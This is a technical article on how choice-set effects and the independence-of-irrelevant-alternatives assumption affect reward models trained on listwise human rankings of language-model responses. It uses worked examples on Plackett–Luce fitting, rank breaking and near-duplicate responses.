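# Choice-set effects when human raters rank several language-model responses at once

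## How rankings of several responses become a reward model

A choice-set effect occurs when the other options shown change how someone judges two options. It matters for language models because some of their training data comes from people ranking several responses to one prompt. Developers fit a reward model to those rankings and use its scores to train the language model. The standard mathematics for fitting the reward model assumes that the order of any two responses depends only on those two.

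### Why developers ask for preferences

After pretraining alone, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a Llama base model the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model generates George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

To turn such a model into an assistant, developers need something to optimise, but nobody knows how to write "a good answer" as a formula. People can usually pick the better of two answers, even when they could not have written either, so developers collect comparisons from raters, the people who compare, rank or score responses. Each preference is relative to the alternatives that the rater saw, so, as Lambert points out, the winning response may well be wrong.

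The reward model, trained on these comparisons, takes a prompt and one response and returns a single score. In the usual design it is a language model with a small extra layer that computes the score from the model's representation of the last token. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so adding 5 to every score does not change the predicted preferences.

Training then uses the score in place of the rater. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Raters next ranked sampled outputs, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the third step, the team trained the language model on 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning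 algorithm. The language model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want. The third step used no new human labels, so it trained the model toward whatever the reward model had learned from the rankings, good or bad.

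### One task from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a language model how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and we sample four responses.

- A: six minutes, then cold water to stop the cooking.
- B: six minutes.
- C: twelve minutes, which gives a hard yolk.
- D: six minutes, at the end of four paragraphs on the chemistry of eggs.

These four responses are the choice set, which is all the responses to one prompt that a rater sees together. The rater reads them and ranks them A, B, D, C. This is listwise collection, in which a rater ranks three or more responses in one task. In pairwise collection, the rater compares two.

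Software then splits the ranking into pairwise comparisons, a step called rank breaking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this one yields six: A over B, A over D, A over C, B over D, B over C and D over C. Each pair becomes a training example made up of the prompt, the higher-ranked response and the lower-ranked one.

Training also needs a rule that links scores to verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference of their scores:

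$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability this formula gives to the rater's verdict.

Suppose the half-trained reward model currently scores A at 1.0, B at 0.1, C at −0.6 and D at 0.4. These scores order five of the six pairs correctly. The exception is B over D, because the long essay scores higher than the bare answer. That pair adds a loss of 0.85, while A over C, whose scores are far apart, adds only 0.18. The average loss over the six pairs is 0.42. The misordered pair has the largest effect on the weight update, pushing B's score up and D's down. With updates like this over tens of thousands of prompts, the scores come to predict what raters prefer.

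### Four to nine responses at a time

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt. Their reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. They used long lists to collect comparisons faster, since ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. A rater who judged those 36 pairs as separate tasks would read 72 responses instead of nine.

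Training cannot treat the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as separate judgments, though. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that comparisons from one ranking task are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs can use the same text for eight separate updates.

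The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element and averaging their losses. The reward model then processes each response once instead of once per pair, which saves much computation, and validation accuracy improved markedly. Lambert notes that the averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from outweighing one with four.

Grouping the pairs fixed the overfitting, but the 36 comparisons are still linked because they all come from one sitting in which the rater judged nine responses against each other. How much independent information such a ranking holds is a separate statistical question.

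### Who collects lists now

The leading laboratories disclose little about how they collect human preferences. Lambert, writing in September 2026, describes this collection as one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. He reports that the largest recent human datasets behind released models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Among recent published datasets, pairwise comparisons are the norm.

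According to Lambert, the most common format is a scale between two responses. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version, which Anthropic used in its early work, has no tie option. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and train only on which response the rater preferred. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a way of keeping that strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair and mark their preference as clear or slight. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), the raters are ordinary users of a product, who choose between two responses from different models.

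Some projects also collect a score for each response. The raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first check each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare responses side by side. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains 31,250 human annotations, which are either ratings from 1 to 5 or preferences between two responses.

Raters are also inconsistent when they compare only two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and some judged them again in a second session. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with 73.9% agreement where the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is small, but it gives a rough first estimate of the noise floor: a rater's order of two responses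 changes about one time in three when nothing else has changed. Researchers have to distinguish any choice-set effect from this noise.

Datasets that still use larger choice sets mostly ask raters to pick the best response. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, has raters score five responses to each prompt for relevance and fluency, then name the one they like most. Its full title nevertheless describes a *pairwise* preference dataset, which suggests that the field gives little weight to how many responses a rater could choose from.

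Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give four as the usual maximum number of responses shown at once. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts with four responses each and chose one response per prompt. The researchers curated three of the four responses to represent the two poles of a value, such as religious and secular, and the middle. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

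The same team then released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Independent samples were too similar, so the team had a model write each set of candidate responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. On everyday prompts, four independent samples included a response with traditional values 15% of the time on average, while four responses written together did so 60% of the time.

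They worry about missing options. A rater offered only an apple and a banana can't reveal a preference for a third fruit. They add that pollsters have long known how much the choice of candidate answers matters, but that work on preference learning has largely overlooked it. A choice-set effect is a different problem, in which an option that is present changes how the rater sees two others. Adding options fixes the first problem but could worsen the second, and we can't tell from the design alone whether it does.

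Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected scores from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. A participant types an opening prompt, and up to four models answer, each instructed to stay within 50 words. The participant rates each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The interface records the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hides the number, so that scores in one conversation do not anchor scores in the next. Participants still see the responses within a conversation side by side and can compare them as they score.

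The top-scoring model then continues the conversation. From the second turn on, the participant scores two responses from that model, which are more alike and receive closer scores. Kirk and colleagues preferred scores partly because they can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse, and partly because they show how strong a preference is. They concede that the slider takes more effort to use and adds noise. To rank the 21 models, they still used pairwise comparisons, counting how often each model beat each of the others, with a tie threshold of 5 points.

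The closest open counterpart to InstructGPT's full rankings is *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations in 35 languages. One of their tasks was to rank two or more replies to the same message. People wrote most of the replies; only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages were synthetic.

When volunteers ranked the same replies differently, the team merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds one order from head-to-head majorities. A pair taken from the merged order may therefore match no single rater's ranking. The resulting models improved less uniformly than InstructGPT had, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers ranked human replies instead of the model's own.

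| Collection | Responses per task | What the rater gives | Pairs from one task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9 | a full ranking | 6 to 36 |
| Kilcher and colleagues | 2 or more | a full ranking | 1 or more |
| Kirk and colleagues, opening turn | up to 4 | a slider score for each | up to 6 |
| *IndoPref* | 5 | two scores for each, then one favourite | 4 from the favourite |
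| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 4 | one favourite | 3 |

None of the 2025 and 2026 collections requires a full ranking. Each task therefore yields fewer pairs, but choice-set effects are still possible, because a rater who picks a favourite out of five also judges it alongside the other four.

### What the formulas take for granted

Rank breaking followed by Bradley–Terry is one way to use a list. The other is to fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It imagines that the rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on down, with odds set by the scores at every step:

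$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k}+e^{r_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}$$

Here $y_1$ is the response ranked first, $y_2$ is the one ranked second, and $r_k$ is the score of the response in place $k$. For the egg responses and the scores above, A comes first with probability 46%, B comes first among the remaining three with probability 35%, and D beats C with probability 73%. The ranking A, B, D, C therefore has a probability of about 12%, compared with 4% if all 24 orders were equally likely. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert mentions the Starling models, an early family of open models, as examples of training with this kind of loss.

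Both models assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on what else is in the choice set. In Plackett–Luce, the chance that A comes first is $e^{r_A}$ divided by a sum over the whole set, and the chance that B comes first is $e^{r_B}$ divided by the same sum, so the sum cancels in the ratio. With only A and B in the set, the scores above give A 71% of first choices and B 29%. Adding C and D lowers those shares to 46% and 19%, but the odds remain about 2.5 to 1.

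Regularity, a weaker condition than IIA, holds when adding an option never raises the share of an existing option. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B, and adding C draws 20 raters from B and none from A. Regularity holds because neither share has risen, but IIA fails because the odds of choosing A over B have risen from 1.5:1 to 3:1. If A's share had risen to 70%, regularity would have failed too. Any violation of regularity also violates IIA, and the usual suspected cause is a decoy, a response clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B.

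A reward model can't detect either kind of failure, because its input is only a prompt and one response. The training example "A over B" is the same whether the rater saw two responses or nine, so if a third response, C, influenced the rater's verdict, that influence carries into the scores of A and B. In the egg example, the rater put A above B with C and D in view, but the reward model was trained as if the rater had seen only A and B. Lambert's list of ways that practice departs from the theory of preference includes the possibility that results vary when people can choose between more than two options, but he doesn't take it further.

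## Turning one ranking into pairs or a Plackett–Luce fit

Take four responses, A to D, with Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. A response's weight is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, so the scores here are 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. The model gives the order A, B, C, D a probability of

$$\frac{4}{8}\times\frac{2}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}=0.125$$

Each denominator is the total weight of the responses still to be ranked.

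As in the egg example, the odds of choosing A over B as the best response don't depend on C and D. Here they are 4/8 to 2/8, or 2 to 1.

The same odds also hold for the order of A and B anywhere in the ranking, though this is less obvious. A comes first half the time and B a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, C or D comes first, and the rater chooses next among A, B and one other response, with weights 4, 2 and 1. A then finishes above B with probability 2/3, so the total is 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 2/3, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for A and B on their own. Rank breaking depends on this property, which Han and Xu (2023) call internal consistency in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*. If we delete some items from a Plackett–Luce ranking, what remains is a Plackett–Luce ranking of the rest, with the same weights.

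### Six pairs are not six observations

Rank breaking turns the order A, B, C, D into six pairs. If they were six separate observations, their joint probability would be the product of their Bradley–Terry probabilities:

$$\frac{4}{6}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.095$$

The true probability is 0.125. Each of the six factors is correct, but multiplying them is valid only if the pairwise verdicts are independent. A ranking has no cycles, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Six independent verdicts with these probabilities would contain at least one cycle 49% of the time. The pairs therefore depend on each other even when every rater follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly, with no choice-set effect.

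Pairs with no response in common are an exception, because they are independent under the model. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this fact in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. In the example, A finishes above C with probability 4/5 and B above D with probability 2/3, and both happen with probability 8/15, the product of the two. A ranking of four therefore contains two pairs that are independent of each other, and a ranking of nine contains four.

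The overlapping pairs in a ranking add information beyond what the non-overlapping pairs provide. If all the responses are equally good, fitting a whole ranking of $K$ responses estimates their scores as precisely as $2(K-H_K)$ separate comparisons spread evenly over the same responses, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. If we split the ranking into pairs and fit those instead, the equivalent number of comparisons falls to $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$.

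| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Equivalent separate pairs, whole ranking fitted | Equivalent separate pairs, split pairs fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The 36 pairs from one of InstructGPT's longest rankings carry about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Computing error bars as if all 36 were independent understates the variance by a factor of 3.3. These figures assume the model is true, and the ranking could carry less information if the rater's judgments depend on the choice set.

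### Two ways to estimate the scores

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the two ways of using a ranking. Let $y^i_1, \dots, y^i_K$ be the responses to prompt $i$ in the order the rater gave them, best first, and let $r_\theta$ be a reward function with parameters $\theta$. The estimator they call MLE$_K$ picks the parameters that make the whole rankings most likely under Plackett–Luce:

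$$\hat\theta_{K}=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{r_\theta(y^i_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r_\theta(y^i_k)}}$$

The other, MLE$_2$, splits each ranking and treats every pair as its own Bradley–Terry observation:

$$\hat\theta_{2}=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<k}\log\frac{e^{r_\theta(y^i_j)}}{e^{r_\theta(y^i_j)}+e^{r_\theta(y^i_k)}}$$

For the single ranking A, B, C, D and the weights above, MLE$_K$ adds up the logarithms of 4/8, 2/4 and 1/2, while MLE$_2$ adds up the logarithms of the six pair probabilities. InstructGPT used MLE$_2$ and grouped the pairs by prompt.

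Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge on the true parameters. With $n$ rankings and $d$ parameters, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Their bound for MLE$_K$ has an extra factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose proof. With enough data, MLE$_K$ is more precise, because maximum likelihood on the true model has the smallest variance and MLE$_2$ does not maximise the true likelihood. They also simulated rankings of four and of nine responses, with three parameters and between 10 and 500 samples. Both errors shrank as the samples grew, and MLE$_K$ had the smaller error, by a wider margin for lists of nine. This matches the calculation for equally good responses, where splitting raises the variance by about 6% for lists of four and 14% for lists of nine.

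These results rest on strong assumptions. The rankings must follow the Plackett–Luce model, which implies IIA, and the reward must be a linear function of known, fixed features of the prompt and response. Zhu and colleagues point out that this amounts to freezing all of a language model except its last layer, whereas InstructGPT could train the whole network. The results also measure error only along directions in which the compared responses differ, so the score for a kind of response that the data hardly cover can be badly wrong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, with four possible actions and pairwise data, a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the optimum on average, however many comparisons it learns from.

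### Why split pairs still give the right scores

MLE$_2$ multiplies the probabilities of pairs split from the same ranking as if the pairs were independent, which they are not. Han and Xu show that it still works because the fitted scores make each item's predicted average rank equal its average rank in the data.

In the example, A's predicted rank is 1 plus its chances of losing to B, C and D, which gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.73. B's is 2.33, and C and D are tied at 2.97. Over many rankings, the observed averages approach these values, and the fit recovers the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so dependence between pairs does not shift the estimate, but it does make the estimate noisier than the same number of independent pairs would.

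Han and Xu prove that the split-pair estimator is consistent under Plackett–Luce, meaning that it converges on the truth as the data grow. In their simulations, its standard deviation was only slightly larger than that of the full fit. Computing error bars for lists of eight also takes 1/720 as much computation with split pairs. This saving matters less for a reward model, since either loss needs only one score per response.

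Han and Xu give each item its own score and need items to appear together in many overlapping lists. A response to a prompt usually appears in only one list, so a reward model has to connect lists through features that responses share across prompts, as in Zhu and colleagues' setting. For reward models, then, the case for splitting rankings into pairs depends on adequate features as well as on raters following the Plackett–Luce model.

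### When splitting gives wrong answers

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that naive splitting can be inconsistent, with an error that stays above zero even with infinite data. Their warning is about partial orderings, in which the rater leaves some of the order out, so it doesn't contradict Han and Xu.

Suppose raters name the best two of our four responses without saying which of the two is better. A rater who names A and B gives us four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Suppose also that we collect pairs from a great many raters who all follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. A is in the top two without B in 39.3% of lists, and B without A in 15.5%. The estimated odds of A over B from these pairs are therefore 2.5 to 1, when the true odds are 2 to 1. For A over C, the estimate is 5.4 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Adding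 raters does not remove this selection bias, because a pair enters the data only when exactly one of its two responses is in the rater's top two.

Asking only for the worst response also fails, because B comes last 3.6 times as often as A although its weight is half of A's. Asking only for the best response recovers the correct 2-to-1 ratio, since A wins 50% of lists and B wins 25%.

Khetan and Oh build on work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, who found which pairs are safe to use. The rule depends on separators. A separator is an item for which we know exactly which items rank above it and which below, with at least one below. For each separator, we may keep its wins over all the items below it if we weight those pairs equally. We have to drop every other pair. In Khetan and Oh's example, a partial ordering of six items yields 13 pairs. Only the items in first and fifth place are separators,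 so we keep six pairs. These are the top item's five wins and the fifth item's win over the last.

If a rater names an unordered best two, the list has no separators, so none of its pairs are safe. In a complete ranking of A to D, the separators A, B and C win three, two and one pairs, which together make up all six. Full splitting and safe splitting therefore give the same pairs for complete rankings, and the two papers agree there.

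Khetan and Oh's result covers the usual formats for collecting preferences, including InstructGPT's complete rankings. It also covers datasets in which raters pick one favourite, as long as developers use only the favourite's wins. It doesn't apply when raters decide for themselves which responses to tie, because it assumes that the collector fixes the shape of the answer in advance, for example "rank your top three". With ties like these, the shape depends on the raters' preferences.

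The weights also affect precision. Khetan and Oh recommend dividing each separator's weight by the number of items below it. In our example, A's three wins would count 1/3 each, B's two wins 1/2 each and C's win 1, so that each choice the rater makes counts once. In their simulations, raters each saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked only their top few. Splitting the rankings into pairs with these weights matched the full maximum-likelihood fit, and equal weights did worse.

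### Where IIA enters

All of this assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which Han and Xu reduce to two conditions. Choices of the best item must satisfy Luce's choice axiom, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the rater must build the ranking from the top down, choosing the best of the remaining items each time.

The Plackett–Luce fit assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because it uses the same weights in every denominator. B's weight is 2 both when it competes with A, C and D for first place and when it competes with only C and D for second. If A's presence changed how B compares with C, no single set of weights would be right for both places.

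In rank breaking, IIA enters when the software assigns 4/6 to "A over B", a probability that ignores C and D.

Rank breaking assumes less than the Plackett–Luce fit does. A rater might work from the bottom up, removing the worst response first, with odds inversely proportional to the weights. This rater also puts A above B with odds of 2 to 1, whatever else is in the set, so rank breaking still finds the right scores. But A now comes first 57% of the time and B 26%, which makes the odds of a first choice 2.2 to 1, and the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.139 instead of 0.125 under Plackett–Luce. A Plackett–Luce fit to these rankings converges on slightly wrong scores. Its extra precision is available only if people rank from the top down, which seems doubtful for someone faced with nine long responses, two of them obviously bad.

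If raters don't satisfy IIA at all, both methods still return scores, and the two sets of scores may differ.

### Savings that may come from the model

*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) studies how many lists it takes to find the best of many items. Ranking the top $m$ items in each list, instead of naming only the winner, reduces the number of lists needed by a factor of $m$. When each answer names only the winner, larger lists help a lot if one item is far better than the rest, but hardly at all if the items are nearly equal. The proofs assume that the answers follow the Plackett–Luce model.

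Wang and colleagues get a similar saving with an algorithm that repeatedly compares the same two items, a candidate and a fixed reference. Since disjoint pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce (PL) model, they can fill a list of $K$ with $K/2$ copies of each item and get $K/2$ independent comparisons from one ranking. This cuts the number of queries by a factor roughly proportional to $K$. They add that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", since a human evaluator is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

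A Plackett–Luce fit can overstate how much information a ranking provides, because the model assumes that the rater makes a fresh random choice at each step. Suppose A has a weight of 2 and B has a weight of 1, and a rater ranks four copies of each. The model predicts that all four copies of A will rank above all four copies of B in only one list out of 15. A real person who prefers A would rank them that way nearly every time, so the four "independent" verdicts would be one verdict recorded four times. No one would collect data this way, but the same worry applies to ordinary lists. Under the model's assumption, the table above treats a ranking of nine responses as equivalent to 12 separate comparisons. The ranking provides much less information if the rater applies one idea to the whole list, such as "shorter is better".

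### Why a good fit doesn't test IIA

In most preference data, how well the fitted model predicts rankings does not test IIA, because IIA concerns what happens when the choice set changes, and each prompt has only one choice set.

Suppose raters who see only A and B split evenly, but adding C makes A look better and raises its odds over B to 2 to 1. If every rater sees all four responses, A to D, the rankings can still fit a Plackett–Luce model with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 perfectly. The rankings would be the same if the odds were 2 to 1 with or without C, so no statistical test on them can detect the choice-set effect. Held-out accuracy won't reveal it either, because the held-out rankings come from the same kind of list and contain the same shift. A reward model that learns the shift will score better on them.

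First choices from a single set of four responses can't test Plackett–Luce, because the model has three score differences to fit three free proportions and so always fits perfectly. Complete rankings of the set have 23 free proportions, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom for testing the model. But these test how the rater builds the ranking, because the model drops the top-ranked response from the formula before the second choice, while the rater can still see it on the screen. Testing IIA itself requires first choices from different subsets. Four responses form six pairs, four triples and one full set, and first choices from all of them have 17 free proportions in total. The model has to fit these with the same three score differences, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom.

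In some data, the same item naturally appears in different choice sets. Han and Xu apply their estimators to horse racing, where a horse can meet different opponents in different races. InstructGPT's lists ranged from four to nine responses, but the length varied between prompts, so a difference between long and short lists could just as well come from the prompts. Testing whether C changes the order of A and B requires showing A and B with C to some raters and without C to others, then checking whether the difference exceeds the noise floor.

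## Near-identical responses and raters who disagree

IIA can fail even when each rater has a fixed opinion of every response, unaffected by the other responses in the set. This can happen whenever some responses are nearly identical and raters have different preferences, both of which are common.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the raters love dogs and half love cats, and the cat lovers don't care which word they get. If raters see only "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If they see all three, the dog lovers still pick "dog" and the cat lovers pick at random between their two words, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Adding "feline" changes the odds of choosing "dog" over "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, although no rater's preferences have changed. A model that satisfies IIA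 must keep the odds at 1:1. It therefore predicts 1/3 for each word, even though half the raters still choose "dog".

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces this puzzle to a 1960 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. Economists usually illustrate it with red and blue buses.

Regularity, the weaker condition, still holds when raters disagree. If each rater's preferences are fixed, a new response can only take first choices away from the existing ones. So if adding a response raises another response's share of first choices, at least one rater's preferences must have changed.

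Near-duplicates are hard to avoid when one language model writes the whole choice set. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few ways of answering, so its samples repeat one answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the set is often an accident of sampling and filtering.

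### Three fits to the same raters

Xu and colleagues also work through an example in which responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ are near-duplicates. 60% of raters like these two equally and prefer both to $y_3$, and the other 40% prefer $y_3$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have a Plackett–Luce weight of 1, the weight $w$ of $y_3$ must be $2/3$ to match the 40–60 split between $y_3$ and $y_1$ in a head-to-head comparison.

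Suppose first that raters only name their favourite. The majority divides its votes between $y_1$ and $y_2$, which get 30% each, and $y_3$ gets 40%. The model predicts a share of $w/(2+w)$ for $y_3$. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives $w = 4/3$, so the reward model scores the minority's answer highest.

Now let the same raters rank all three, and fit the rankings with Plackett–Luce. A majority rater puts $y_1$ and $y_2$ on top in either order, which has probability $\frac{1}{2+w}\times\frac{1}{1+w}$. A minority rater puts $y_3$ first and the other two in either order, which has probability $\frac{w}{2+w}\times\frac{1}{2}$. Leaving out constants, the average log-likelihood per rater is

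$$\ell(w)=0.4\ln w-\ln(2+w)-0.6\ln(1+w)$$

Its derivative is zero when $1.2w^2+w-0.8=0$, which gives $w=1/2$. The order is right, but $y_3$ now scores too low. First places alone would give $w=4/3$. Second places lower the estimate to 1/2, because anyone who puts $y_1$ first belongs to the majority and always puts $y_2$ ahead of $y_3$. Plackett–Luce treats the second choice as a fresh draw from the remaining responses, although the first choice has already shown which group the rater belongs to.

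The third option is to split the same rankings into pairs. $y_3$ beats $y_1$ and $y_2$ in 40% of rankings each, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three rates exactly with $w=2/3$.

The errors grow with the number of near-duplicates. In this table, the raters still split 60/40 and there is still a single $y_3$, but the number of versions of the majority's answer varies.

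| Versions of the majority's answer | First choices only | Plackett–Luce on full rankings | Split pairs from full rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5.33 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Having near-duplicates in the choice set lowers an answer's share of first choices but raises its weight in a Plackett–Luce fit to full rankings. The increase can be large enough to place the answer above one that most raters prefer. If 55% of raters prefer $y_3$ and 45% prefer the two near-duplicates, the fit gives $y_3$ a weight of 0.98, compared with 1 for each near-duplicate.

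So rank breaking does best here, even though it is statistically less efficient when Plackett–Luce holds. Xu and colleagues suggest in their closing remarks that converting feedback on a list into several pairwise choices could be more robust, though it might have other flaws. In this example the conversion helps only if raters rank every response. If they name only a favourite, 30% of them prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ and 40% prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ in the resulting pairs, which again gives odds of 4/3 in favour of $y_3$. Several of the recent datasets described earlier ask for one favourite out of four or five.

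### When the popular answer loses

Xu and colleagues' Proposition 4 generalises the first of these fits. Responses fall into two categories, and each rater wants one category and is indifferent among the responses inside it. A language model samples each choice set of $K$ responses independently, with every response in a category equally likely, and raters name a favourite. The reward model learns one score per category, and the language model then trains on those scores. Let $p$ be the share of raters who want category 1, and $\zeta$ the chance that a sampled response belongs to category 1. For sets of three or more, the trained model's probability of producing category 1 goes to zero as the data grow, whenever

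$$p<F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^{K}}{1-\zeta^{K}-(1-\zeta)^{K}}$$

$F(\zeta)$ is the average share of category 1 responses in the choice sets that contain both categories. If the two categories had equal scores, the model would predict that raters pick category 1 at a rate equal to that share. When raters pick it less often, the fitted model gives it a lower score than category 2, even if most raters prefer category 1.

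In the paper's simulations, 60% of raters wanted category 1, and the starting language model produced it 80% of the time. $F(0.8)$ is 0.66 for sets of four and 0.77 for sets of nine, so a 60% majority is too small for category 1 to score higher. For pairs, $F$ is 1/2 whatever $\zeta$ is, so the majority's category always scores higher. As the formula predicts, the simulated models learned to produce category 1 from pairs and category 2 from larger sets. The more often the starting model gives the popular answer, the more likely this failure becomes, because more versions of that answer compete for the same votes.

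The damage depends on how strongly the language model is optimized against the scores. In Xu and colleagues' objective, the reward term grows with the number of comparisons, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a fixed weight. With enough data, even a small gap in scores therefore leads the model to put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. For sets of four in the simulated setting, category 2 gets only 1.35 times the weight of category 1. If the reward and penalty had equal weight regardless of the amount of data, the share of popular answers would move in the wrong direction, but only from 80% to about 75%. Halpern and colleagues also note that when the penalty is weak, small errors in the reward can shift a large amount of probability.

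Near-duplicates cause problems for a few training methods even when raters compare only two responses at a time. One such method is inclusive learning, which uses the language model's own log-probability for a response as its score. Suppose every pair has one response from each category and raters again prefer category 1 by 60 to 40. The model must then make each category 1 response 1.5 times as probable as each category 2 response. If category 1 contains 10 responses and category 2 contains $n$, category 1 has a total probability of $15/(15+n)$. This is the intended 60% when $n$ is 10, but only 13% when $n$ is 100. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to favour long answers, since there are far more possible thousand-word answers than ten-word ones.

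### One prompt and simulated raters

Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a real reward model. Their prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 usually also said something about who he was. They built 800 training queries with one response from each model, and another 800 with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses.

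GPT-4 also simulated the raters. The researchers instructed it to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in 70%. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats. The researchers then trained a reward model built on a small PaLM 2 language model, tested it on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over three runs.

The reward model trained on pairs predicted the simulated rater's choice about 70% of the time. That is roughly the most any single score could achieve, since some raters want short answers and others want long ones. The reward model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher. The same arithmetic as in the three-response case predicts this result. The short answer gets 30% of first choices and the three long ones split the other 70%, about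 23% each, so the short answer's fitted weight is about 1.3 times that of a long one.

The paper's explanation of the result contains a slip. In its example, a rater picks the concise response 2/5 of the time against one informative response, and the paper claims that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 against three informative responses. It would actually fall to 2/11. The 2/3 figure is the probability that a model fitted to the sets of four would assign to the concise response winning a later head-to-head comparison.

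The experiment shows that fitting first choices with an IIA model can reverse the scores of a working neural reward model on real text. It is not evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 made every choice and the researchers introduced the disagreement themselves. They mention similar results for other prompts but present results for only this one. Because the simulated raters chose only their favourite, the result doesn't apply to InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings into pairs, which gave the right answer in the worked example.

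### What pairs leave out

Pairwise comparisons avoid this failure, but they also hide the structure that causes it. In the pet example every pair splits 50 to 50, including "cat" against "feline". Three unrelated pets, each the favourite of a third of raters, could produce the same pairwise results. The two cases differ only when raters choose from all three. The shares are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with the synonym, and 1/3 each with the unrelated pets.

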